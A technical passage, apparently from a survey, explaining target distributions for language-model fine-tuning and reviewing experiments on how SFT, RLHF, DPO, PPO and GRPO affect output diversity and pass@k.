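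$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

In the example, the last term is log 2, or 0.69. A policy that gives each correct answer a probability of one third has a divergence of 1.35 from the base model, and the extra 0.66 is its divergence from *p*.

For constraints on the whole distribution, the target becomes π_base(*y*) exp(λφ(*y*)), rescaled to sum to one, where φ(*y*) is 1 if the text has the desired feature and 0 otherwise. If the base model mentions women in 20% of texts and the designer wants 50%, λ is log 4, which makes texts that mention women four times as probable relative to the others and keeps the ratios within each group the same. Khalifa and colleagues find λ by sampling texts from the base model, weighting them by exp(λφ), and adjusting λ until the weighted share matches the desired one. This target is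 also the RLHF optimum for the reward λφ with β = 1. A score for single texts can therefore produce a 50% share, but only with a KL penalty and a score calculated for that purpose.

Kruszewski and colleagues also use the filtered base model as their target for theorem proving. This target keeps the base model's variety among correct answers, so if A, B and C are completely dissimilar, their Vendi score is 1.8 before and after filtering.

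Whether the base model's ratios are worth preserving depends on what they mean. A is 20 times as probable as C, but that may be because of the training text or because A is shorter, not because A is better. Someone who needs C will find it in 34% of batches of ten samples from the filtered target, compared with 18% from the base model. But the ratios also contain information about which texts are sensible. A bizarre text that the checker wrongly accepts stays rare under the filtered target as long as the base model rarely writes it.

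### Probability proportional to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its non-negative reward. The name comes from an analogy with flowing water, which *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. Flow enters at the empty text, divides at each token, and leaves at the complete answers, where the outflow must equal the reward.

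Suppose the opening word "Let" leads to two answers with rewards 3 and 1, and "Assume" leads to one answer with reward 2. The flow through "Let" must be 4 and the total flow 6. A policy that divides its probability in proportion to flow chooses "Let" with probability 4/6 and then the first answer with probability 3/4. It therefore produces that answer half the time, which matches the answer's share of the total reward.

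Sinha and colleagues aim at the same target by changing the reward. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that frequent answers no longer pull ahead. In their simplified model, the score *z* of outcome *i* then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

This is zero when *p*ᵢ equals the outcome's share of the total reward. Training has to treat the divisor as a constant, because otherwise the expected scaled reward would be Σ *p* × *r*/*p* = Σ *r*, which is the same for every policy.

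In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of sampled answers. If a group of eight contains six copies of A, one of B and one wrong answer, each A receives a reward of 8/6 and the single B receives 8, so both outcomes receive 8 in total. An outcome missing from the group receives no reward. C has a probability of 0.02, so it is missing from 85% of groups of this size, and the method can be slow to find the answers whose probability most needs raising.

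With rewards of 0 and 1, the target gives A, B and C one third each, whatever their ratios in the base model. A KL penalty restores some of the base model's influence. For graded rewards, the target depends on where the reward scale starts. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 give odds of 2 to 1, but adding 1 to both changes the odds to 4 to 3. Targets based on exponentiated reward would not change. Poor answers can also outweigh good ones if there are enough of them. If 100 good answers have a reward of 1 and a million poor ones have a reward of 0.01, the poor ones get 99% of the probability.

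### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the RLHF objective and change the reward so that its optimum treats all good answers alike. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It counts an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ, and picks as an anchor *z* the good answer in the batch that is most probable under the reference model. The new reward is

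$$\bar R(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau \\ R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } R(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

Good answers that the reference model rarely gives earn a bonus. In the example, with β = 0.1 and A as the anchor, A keeps its reward of 1, B gets 1.16 and C gets 1.30. The bonus exactly cancels the reference probability in the RLHF optimum, because for every good answer

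$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on *y*. The target probability is therefore almost exactly one third for each correct answer, with about 0.002% left for wrong ones.

Ten samples from this target include C 98% of the time. That is a clear gain if the good answers really are equally good, as when a model has to pick a random number. However, MARA discards the reference model's probabilities and any difference in reward above the threshold. A faulty proof that the checker accepts becomes as probable as A, however odd it looks, and an answer that barely reaches τ becomes as probable as the best one.

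Giving every text equal probability favours kinds of answer that can be worded in more ways. If method A can be written out in 1,000 ways and method C in ten, A becomes 100 times as probable as C. Reward-proportional sampling has the same problem when it treats each text as a separate outcome, though inverse probability scaling can group texts by their final result. The filtered target avoids the problem because it sums the base model's probabilities, which do not grow just because a method has many wordings.

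### Targets based on human preferences

On questions of opinion no automatic check exists. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, in which the target is the reward model's own distribution of preferences:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

With two possible answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a model trained on an 80% to 20% preference gives the two answers in those proportions. Xiao and colleagues want this match only for prompts without a single correct answer.

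To find a training objective with this optimum, they add an unknown function *R*(π(*y*)) to the reward and work out what it must be. For a fixed prompt, the best policy maximises Σ πᵢ(*r*ᵢ + *R*(πᵢ)) while its probabilities sum to one. At the maximum,

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

The target requires *r*ᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

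The two constants do not affect the optimum. For example, with *k* possible responses, the average of *C*₂/π is *kC*₂ for every policy. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the policy's entropy. The objective is therefore the expected reward plus entropy with a weight of exactly 1, and it has no reference model.

Without a reference model, only the reward discourages nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its text became unreadable. They suspect the cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens. If a billion of them made sense and the reward model scored the rest 87 points lower, nonsense would still get more than half of the probability. For comparison, a gap of 3 points already corresponds to a 95% preference.

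They solve this by dividing the responses into natural and meaningless text. They keep the −log π term for natural text and use −log(π/ε) for the rest, where ε is a small number. This multiplies the probability of each meaningless response by ε relative to the natural ones, while the relative probabilities of the natural responses still match the preferences. The designer must now decide what counts as natural text, a distinction that previously came from the reference model.

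Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. Soft Preference Learning splits the KL penalty into the policy's entropy *H*(π) and a cross-entropy *H*(π, π_ref), which is low when the reference model finds the policy's responses probable, and weights them separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

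There is also a version that trains directly on preference pairs. Its loss, which equals DPO's when α = β, is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Suppose again that 80% of people prefer one of two answers, but the reference model gives the other nine times as often. RLHF gives the preferred answer 31% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds are 4 × (1/9)^0.1, or 3.2 to 1, so the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 76% of the time. Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, but the match is exact only if the reference model is uniform or β is zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, the method is preference matching.

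The smaller β/α is, the less the reference model protects against nonsense. At a ratio of 0.1, a text that is 10³⁰ times less probable than another under the reference model becomes only 1,000 times less probable, before accounting for the reward. Slocum and colleagues compare α/β to a temperature applied to whole responses. Unlike the usual token-by-token temperature, it preserves the order of the responses by probability. They got the best results with α between β and 1.

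*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reverses the usual reasoning. It assumes that an ideal language model π\* exists and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\pi^*(a)^\gamma}{\pi^*(a)^\gamma + \pi^*(b)^\gamma}$$

Fitting this formula to preference pairs gives preference maximum likelihood, with the loss −log σ(γ log π(*a*⁺)/π(*a*⁻)) for a preferred response *a*⁺ and a rejected one *a*⁻. This is the DPO loss without the reference model, and the paper adds a separate KL penalty in practice. A second objective first trains a reward model, then fits the policy to its predicted preference probabilities instead of to single choices. A third minimises the reverse KL to the estimated target. This amounts to RLHF with an entropy bonus of weight γ, or Soft Preference Learning with α = γ + β.

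The paper proves that all three objectives approach π\* as the number *n* of comparisons grows. For preference maximum likelihood without the KL penalty, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where π̂ is the trained policy and Π is the set of policies that training can choose from. Doubling the data halves the bound. Because the error is a forward KL, a small value also means that the trained policy has not dropped responses to which the target gives substantial probability. By contrast, RLHF with a fixed β never fully leaves the reference model, and RLHF with β shrinking to zero collapses.

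Besides the formula for choices, the guarantee assumes that Π is finite and contains π\*, that the labelled responses cover the target's responses well enough, as measured by *C*, and that the log-probabilities stay within a distance *R* of their average. The bound's hidden constant grows exponentially with *R*. If each token has a probability of about one half, two responses that differ in length by 100 tokens differ by about 70 in log-probability, so *R* must be at least 35. The bound is then too loose to be much use for datasets of realistic size.

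The theorem also assumes that γ is known, although γ cannot be inferred from comparisons alone. If one response is preferred to another 80% of the time, the target odds between them are 4 to 1 when γ is 1, but about a million to 1 when γ is 0.1. *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting to tune, usually between 0 and 1. The proof therefore guarantees convergence to the target, but it does not guarantee that the target is diverse.

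The table compares the targets on the mathematics example, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. It treats each answer as a single text.

| Target | Wrong | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Filtered base model | 0% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Soft Preference Learning (α = 0.2, β = 0.1) | 0.4% | 59.6% | 26.6% | 13.3% |
| MARA (β = 0.1) | 0.002% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
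| Proportional to reward | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Preference matching | 10.9% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% |

Preference matching gives the wrong answer a probability of 11% because a reward gap of 1 means that 27% of labellers would choose it over any one correct answer. Their preference is worth preserving if they hold a different opinion, but not if they made a mistake in algebra.

### Forward KL from the policy's own samples

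For most of these targets, a program can calculate how probable one text is relative to another but cannot easily draw samples. The distributional policy gradient (DPG) algorithm, which Khalifa and colleagues adapted for their constraints, gets around this by weighting samples from the policy. The gradient of the forward KL is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

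The middle expression is supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target. The last one has the form of a policy gradient, with *p*/π in place of the reward. Korbak and colleagues subtract 1 from this ratio, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces its noise. They stress that DPG still does not maximise a reward. The average of *p*/π is 1 for every policy, so training cannot increase it.

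At the start of the example, the ratio of the filtered target's probability to the policy's is 2 for every correct answer and 0 for the wrong answer. If training later makes B too rare, B's ratio rises and the next updates favour it. Inverse probability scaling also makes this correction, unlike an ordinary reward of 1 for every correct answer, because *r*/*p* is DPG's ratio with the reward as the target. With exact probabilities, it therefore minimises a forward KL to the reward-proportional distribution, although Sinha and colleagues present it as a repair to reward maximisation.

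The ratio can become extremely noisy for long texts. If the target gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the policy does, the ratio for the whole text is about 21,000, and one sample can dominate an update. Khalifa and colleagues reduce this noise by sampling from a separate proposal model. The proposal starts as the base model, and they replace it with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target than the proposal is.

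Training toward the filtered target also requires the base model's pass rate *Z* on each problem, which Kruszewski and colleagues estimate by sampling. When no sample is correct, the estimate is zero, so the hardest problems provide no usable target. Kruszewski and colleagues also show that if all samples come from the base model, the method reduces to rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is supervised training on the base model's correct answers.

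### Between forward and reverse KL

Go and colleagues generalise DPG to any *f*-divergence. They prove that its gradient is the average of *f*′(π/*p*) ∇log π over the policy's samples, so −*f*′(π/*p*) takes the place of the reward. Kruszewski and colleagues apply this to the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. (This α is unrelated to the entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning.) The resulting method, α-DPG, uses the pseudo-reward

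$$R_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right]$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes DPG's *p*/π − 1. As α approaches 1, it becomes log(*p*/π), the pseudo-reward for reverse KL.

Suppose training has brought the policy to 85% for A, 4% for B, 1% for C and 10% for wrong answers, while the filtered target is still 80%, 16%, 4% and 0%. The table gives the pseudo-rewards.

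| α | A | B and C | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | −0.06 | 3.00 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 2.00 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −0.06 | 1.49 | −10 |
| approaching 1 (reverse KL) | −0.06 | 1.39 | −∞ |

Raising α reduces the incentive to restore the missing correct answers and greatly increases the penalty for errors. At α = 1 the penalty is the reverse KL, which is infinite for any policy that gives any probability to an answer the target excludes. Reinforcement learning with a positive β avoids this because its target gives wrong answers a small probability.

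Kruszewski and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − α) in practice and cap the pseudo-reward at a maximum *M* to limit noise. With α = 0.9, B and C then get 0.15, A gets −0.006 and wrong answers get −1. As α approaches 1, the correction among correct answers vanishes, because the scaled values approach 0 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one. These are the usual rewards of 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted, which does not change the expected gradient, so the method becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

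This explains more precisely how reverse KL could reduce diversity in a policy that has not reached its target. Updates near α = 1 train the policy almost entirely to avoid errors. If training stops early, or the model cannot represent the target, the model may therefore have lost B and C without ever being trained much to recover them.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward objective does not, in general, give the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target distribution. The usual intuition that minimising forward KL makes a policy cover every mode therefore does not carry over.

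### FlowRL's loss and its learned partition function

FlowRL, Zhu and colleagues' method, turns the flow analogy into a loss for language models. Multiplying the flow's divisions along the path to a complete answer gives the condition *Z*π(*y*) = reward, where *Z* is the total flow. Zhu and colleagues use exp(β*r*) as the reward and penalise the squared error in the logarithm of this condition, which is known as the trajectory-balance loss:

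$$\big(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta\,r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Computing *Z* by summing exp(β*r*) over all possible answers is impossible in practice, so a small neural network with parameters φ is trained to predict *Z* from the prompt. Its output is called the learned partition function. If the loss is zero for every answer, the policy equals exp(β*r*) divided by the predicted *Z*, and the prediction must be correct because the policy's probabilities sum to one.

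For answers sampled from the current policy, the expected gradient of the loss with respect to the policy is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{Z_\phi\,\pi(y)}{e^{\beta r(y)}}\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

which is twice the gradient of the reverse KL from the policy to the target. FlowRL therefore minimises the same kind of divergence as RLHF. The value of *Z* does not even affect this expected gradient, because the average of ∇log π is zero. It acts as a baseline that reduces noise. Zhu and colleagues say that they use reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy, but DPG minimises a forward KL under the same restriction.

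Zhu and colleagues define FlowRL's target by multiplying exp(β*r) by the reference model's probability. This is the RLHF optimum with a KL coefficient of 1/β, or about 0.067 at their setting of β = 15. At that setting, with rewards of 0 and 1, the mathematics example would give almost exactly the filtered target's 80%, 16% and 4%. FlowRL's contrast between matching a distribution and maximising reward therefore applies to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but not to RLHF as usually defined.

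The loss that Zhu and colleagues use in training differs from the one in their proof. To keep gradients stable over thousands of tokens, they divide the log-probabilities by the length |*y*| of the answer. They also replace each reward with r̂, which measures how far it lies from the average of its group. Setting this modified loss to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(|y|\,(\beta\,\hat r(y) - \log Z_\phi)\big)$$

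Length now affects the target. Correct answers of equal length and equal r̂ keep their ratios, but if B were twice as long as A and C, its share would rise from 16% to about 25%.

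## Controlled experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

The theory doesn't settle whether RLHF reduces output diversity more than SFT does, so researchers have to measure it. The most direct way is to train copies of one pretrained model on the same task by different methods and compare their samples.

### RLHF and SFT on Reddit summaries

Kirk and colleagues ran the most cited experiment of this kind. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which contains about 120,000 posts with summaries. For SFT, they trained the model to reproduce these summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and trained a copy of the SFT model against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

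Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. It draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward. If RLHF reduces diversity and best-of-16 does not, the reward model alone cannot be the cause.

The RLHF model's summaries of any one post varied much less than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. The LLaMA results appear in charts, but the appendix gives exact values for a similar experiment with OPT, an older family of open models. The table shows per-input diversity for the smallest and largest OPT models.

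| Measure | SFT, 125M | RLHF, 125M | SFT, 6.7B | RLHF, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Sentence-BERT distance (meaning) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| NLI score (contradiction) | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.06 | −1.54 |

The largest RLHF model wrote almost the same summary every time, with a Sentence-BERT distance of only 0.06. The loss of diversity with LLaMA was smaller but still large.

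The NLI score fell sharply for the OPT models but showed no meaningful difference for the LLaMA models. The fall for OPT probably reflects repetition, because nearly identical sentences entail each other. It does not show that the SFT model's summaries disagreed about a post's content in any useful way.

For LLaMA, the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model write more similar text whatever the input. The OPT results weaken that claim. At 125 million parameters, the Sentence-BERT distance across posts fell from 0.73 with SFT to 0.63 with RLHF, but at 6.7 billion both models had a distance of 0.73 and an EAD of 0.87.

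For LLaMA, best-of-16 scored about as high as SFT or higher on across-input diversity in both wording and meaning, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model cannot fully explain the loss of diversity across posts. They did not report best-of-16's per-input diversity, which would have required 256 samples per post to get 16 selected summaries. The experiment does not show whether the much larger per-input loss comes from the reward model's ranking or from reinforcement learning.

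Best-of-*N* and PPO also depart from the SFT model by different amounts. The KL divergence between best-of-*N* and the model it samples from is at most log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 1.84 for *N* = 16, while PPO has no such limit. Part of any difference between them could therefore come from the size of this departure rather than the method itself.

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity at a sampling temperature of 1, but best-of-16 produced better summaries at 0.7. Some of the SFT model's extra diversity at temperature 1 therefore probably came from poor summaries. A stricter test would lower the SFT model's temperature until its summaries were as good as possible, then compare its diversity with the RLHF model's.

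### The KL coefficient

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher coefficients gave less varied summaries for each post, and generally worse ones. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, so it might have been expected to preserve more of that model's variety.

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that the optimal policy approaches the SFT model as β grows, because the SFT model was more diverse than the RLHF model. The policies trained with the largest coefficients had therefore probably not reached their optimum. If so, the experiment is evidence of how PPO behaves at those settings, not of what the penalty would do if training reached the optimum.

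*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found the expected effect over a much narrower range. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, increased diversity and lowered the average reward. Neither result gives a general rule, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward.

### Generalisation and instruction following

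Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between diversity and generalisation (performance on inputs unlike the training data). They tested generalisation in summarisation by running the Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries, and RLHF won more often than SFT on both Reddit posts and news. But win rates dropped by a similar amount from Reddit to news for all methods, and best-of-16 outperformed RLHF on both.

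The size of the gain on news also depends on the judge. Human labellers checked a sample of 25 inputs from each test set. On the news sample, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while the human labellers preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The sample is far too small to show that there is no gain, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the gain's exact size.

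RLHF's advantage over SFT in generalisation was clearer on instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues evaluated existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from human feedback. On an easier set of new instructions, performance fell by about the same amount for RLHF and SFT. On a harder set, in which each prompt asked for several connected steps, it fell much less for RLHF.

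However, initial diversity tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference between RLHF and SFT. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures were the reason, since these suit short outputs such as single sentences. The RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which can distort the scores. The strongest evidence for better generalisation and the evidence for lower diversity therefore come from different tasks. In summarisation, RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs and produced less varied outputs, but it did not reduce the drop in quality between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

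Whether better outputs are worth the loss of diversity depends on how people use the model. Someone who reads only one summary of each post benefits from a better summary and isn't affected by the lost diversity. But generating many stories, or many test prompts to expose a model's weaknesses, requires varied outputs, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable for those uses.

Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the loss of diversity also occurs in instruction following. They were testing a bonus for exploring unfamiliar text, and trained SFT and ordinary RLHF models for comparison. Their RLHF runs used PPO on four newer models, with TL;DR for summaries and UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, for instructions. They sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts at temperature 1. The table converts their Sentence-BERT similarities to distances, so higher values mean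 more variety.

| Model | Summaries, SFT | Summaries, RLHF | Instructions, SFT | Instructions, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

RLHF reduced variety of meaning in all eight comparisons, though by much less than in the OPT experiments. Measures of varied wording mostly fell too. One exception was Gemma-7B on instructions, where the share of distinct n-grams rose from 0.21 to 0.23 even as the answers became more similar in meaning, so the loss could not be detected from that score alone.

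Summarisation is an unusual task to base a general conclusion on. A post contains limited information, and a good summary has to include the main points, so some convergence is desirable. The instruction-following results matter more for everyday chatbot use, but many instructions also have a narrow range of good answers. None of these scores distinguishes useful alternatives from unnecessary ones.

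### Token-level and output-level diversity

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguishes the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs. O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled set-up, measured both after each stage, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently.

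Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can differ widely. Suppose one model chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at 20 points in a 100-token answer. It can produce about a million different texts, all with the same meaning. Another model is equally likely to recommend roads or a library, and that choice determines every other token. Its token-level entropy is one twentieth of the first model's, but its answers include two different recommendations.

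A study that tracks only token probabilities could therefore attribute the loss of diversity to the wrong stage of training. The stage responsible may also differ between models. Karouzos and colleagues credit O'Mahony and colleagues with tracing the loss in creative tasks to reward-based training, but found in their own work on Olmo 3, a family of open models, that the stage depends on the training data.

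### DPO and PPO on the same data

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy when they use the same reference model and β, so a consistent difference in practice would have to come from limited data or the training process. Two studies from 2026 used both methods to train models on the same preferences.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries and measured its diversity on news articles. They used the same measures as Kirk and colleagues, again with 500 prompts and 16 samples each at temperature 1. Both DPO and PPO used a β of 0.1. The SFT examples came from Reddit, news or both, depending on the run, but the human preferences always concerned Reddit summaries.

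Another set of runs used no human preferences. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, wrote summaries of the news articles. These summaries served as the SFT examples and as the preferred answer in every preference pair. The original human-written summaries were the rejected answers. Karouzos and colleagues call this pseudo-labelling.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student research workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) studied instruction following with LLaMA-7B. They started every method from the AlpacaFarm SFT model and trained on a mixture of general and safety preferences. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in four test sets, including TL;DR summarisation. The table gives Sentence-BERT distances at temperature 1 for both studies. The studies used different embedding models, so the values are comparable only within a row.

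| Study | Condition | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | SFT on Reddit | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| | SFT on Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | SFT on news | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| | Pseudo-labelled news | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Janiak and colleagues | AlpacaFarm test set | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| | AlpacaEval | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| | Sequential Instructions | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
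| | TL;DR summaries | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

DPO did not preserve more diversity than PPO in general. It scored higher in two of the eight rows and lower in six, but several of the gaps are 0.03 or less and could easily change with another training run. Results on EAD, which measures diversity of wording, were also mixed. DPO scored 0.75 and PPO 0.63 when SFT used only Reddit data, but DPO scored 0.72 and PPO 0.76 when it used mixed data.

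These results do not establish that PPO is better for diversity, because the two methods changed the models by different amounts. In Karouzos and colleagues' runs on Reddit data alone, a judge model preferred the generated summaries of Reddit posts to the human references 90% of the time for DPO, 60% for SFT and 44% for PPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's drop below SFT partly to unstable training. PPO's low diversity in these runs therefore accompanied a loss of quality on the task it was trained on, although its win rate on news rose from 36% to 60%.

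The tie in the row for SFT on news has a different explanation. DPO barely changed that model, whose win rate on news went from 55% to 57%, so the model kept its diversity.

Janiak and colleagues set β to 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. They chose PPO's penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because above that the model refused too many harmless requests. This restriction may explain why PPO lost so little diversity. They state that every method they tested except ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, reduced diversity below the SFT level. But in their own figures, PPO is slightly more diverse than SFT on two of the four test sets.

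To isolate the effect of the algorithm, researchers would need to train models with DPO and PPO from the same SFT model, using several values of β and several random seeds. They could then compare the diversity of models with equal win rates. Without that comparison, a method can appear to preserve diversity just because the model it trained learned less from the preferences.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. With SFT on Reddit, its distance was 0.35, compared with 0.21 for PPO and 0.24 for DPO. Its win rate on news was 59%, close to DPO's 58% and PPO's 60%. GRPO thus kept more variety at similar quality on news, although DPO had a far higher win rate on Reddit posts. KTO, a direct preference method that learns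 from single answers labelled good or bad, had an even higher distance of 0.41. Whether a method uses reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to how much diversity it loses.

### The training data and the temperature

The choice of training examples affected diversity more than the choice of method did. SFT alone produced a distance of 0.46 when its examples came from Reddit, 0.30 when they came from news, and 0.07 when the larger model wrote them. Switching from human-written to model-written news summaries removed about three quarters of the variety without any reward or preference training.

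Karouzos and colleagues show that, after DPO on pseudo-labels, the model summarised articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology with the same template, which began "The article discusses". A search for the template's phrases found them in about 10% of the DPO model's summaries, about the same rate as in the larger model's, but in only 0.2% of the human references. The judge model still preferred the templated summaries, since it compared one summary at a time and could not detect the repetition.

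Reinforcement learning increased diversity in this setting. The SFT model trained on pseudo-labels had a distance of 0.07, while PPO reached 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. GRPO's win rate on news was 80%, compared with 83% for SFT, so the added diversity came with little loss of quality. This is consistent with the theory, in which an optimal policy can be broader than a narrow reference model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on the model's own samples limits how closely it copies the larger model's templates, though they did not test that explanation separately.

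These results suggest that the difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models depends partly on the SFT data. A model trained on many people's writing, as in Kirk and colleagues' main experiment, has a wide range of styles to imitate, while one trained on a single model's answers may already be narrow before preference training begins. AlpacaFarm's SFT examples came from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. This may be another reason why Kirk and colleagues found no loss of diversity in the instruction-following models, and why Janiak and colleagues found so little.

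Temperature can also affect diversity more than the training method does. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the SFT model's distance on the AlpacaFarm test set from 0.07 to 0.26, while switching from SFT to PPO or DPO changed the distance by only about 0.01. The higher temperature did not consistently reduce factual accuracy, so a user of these models could gain much more variety by changing the temperature than by choosing a different training method. A moderate increase in temperature would not help with a fully collapsed model, because it cannot make an answer common if its probability is almost zero.

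### Verifiable rewards and pass@k

In mathematics, answers can be checked automatically, so researchers can test whether the lost variety would have been useful. They usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, which can fall for larger *k* even as pass@1 rises. Suppose a model initially has a 40% chance of solving each question on any attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but its pass@10 falls from 0.99 to 0.60, making it less useful to someone who can check ten answers.

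Dang and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that as SFT on reasoning tasks continued, pass@1 improved but pass@k deteriorated rapidly. Later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. They attribute the early decline to SFT concentrating probability on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question. Because the decline in their experiments began before reinforcement learning, a comparison that started from the finished SFT model would have missed it.

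Other studies compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to the model it started from. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) cites several groups, including Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that the trained model solves more questions with one attempt at each, but the starting model solves more when both get many attempts per question, for example 512.

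This crossover is good evidence that training narrowed the range of final answers, but weaker evidence that it removed valid methods of solution. Song and colleagues found that a model gave fewer than 50 different final answers to a question on average, even with many samples. Over hundreds of attempts, some correct answers may therefore come from lucky guesses or faulty reasoning. Pass@k counts these as successes, so the starting model does not necessarily reason better on the additional questions.

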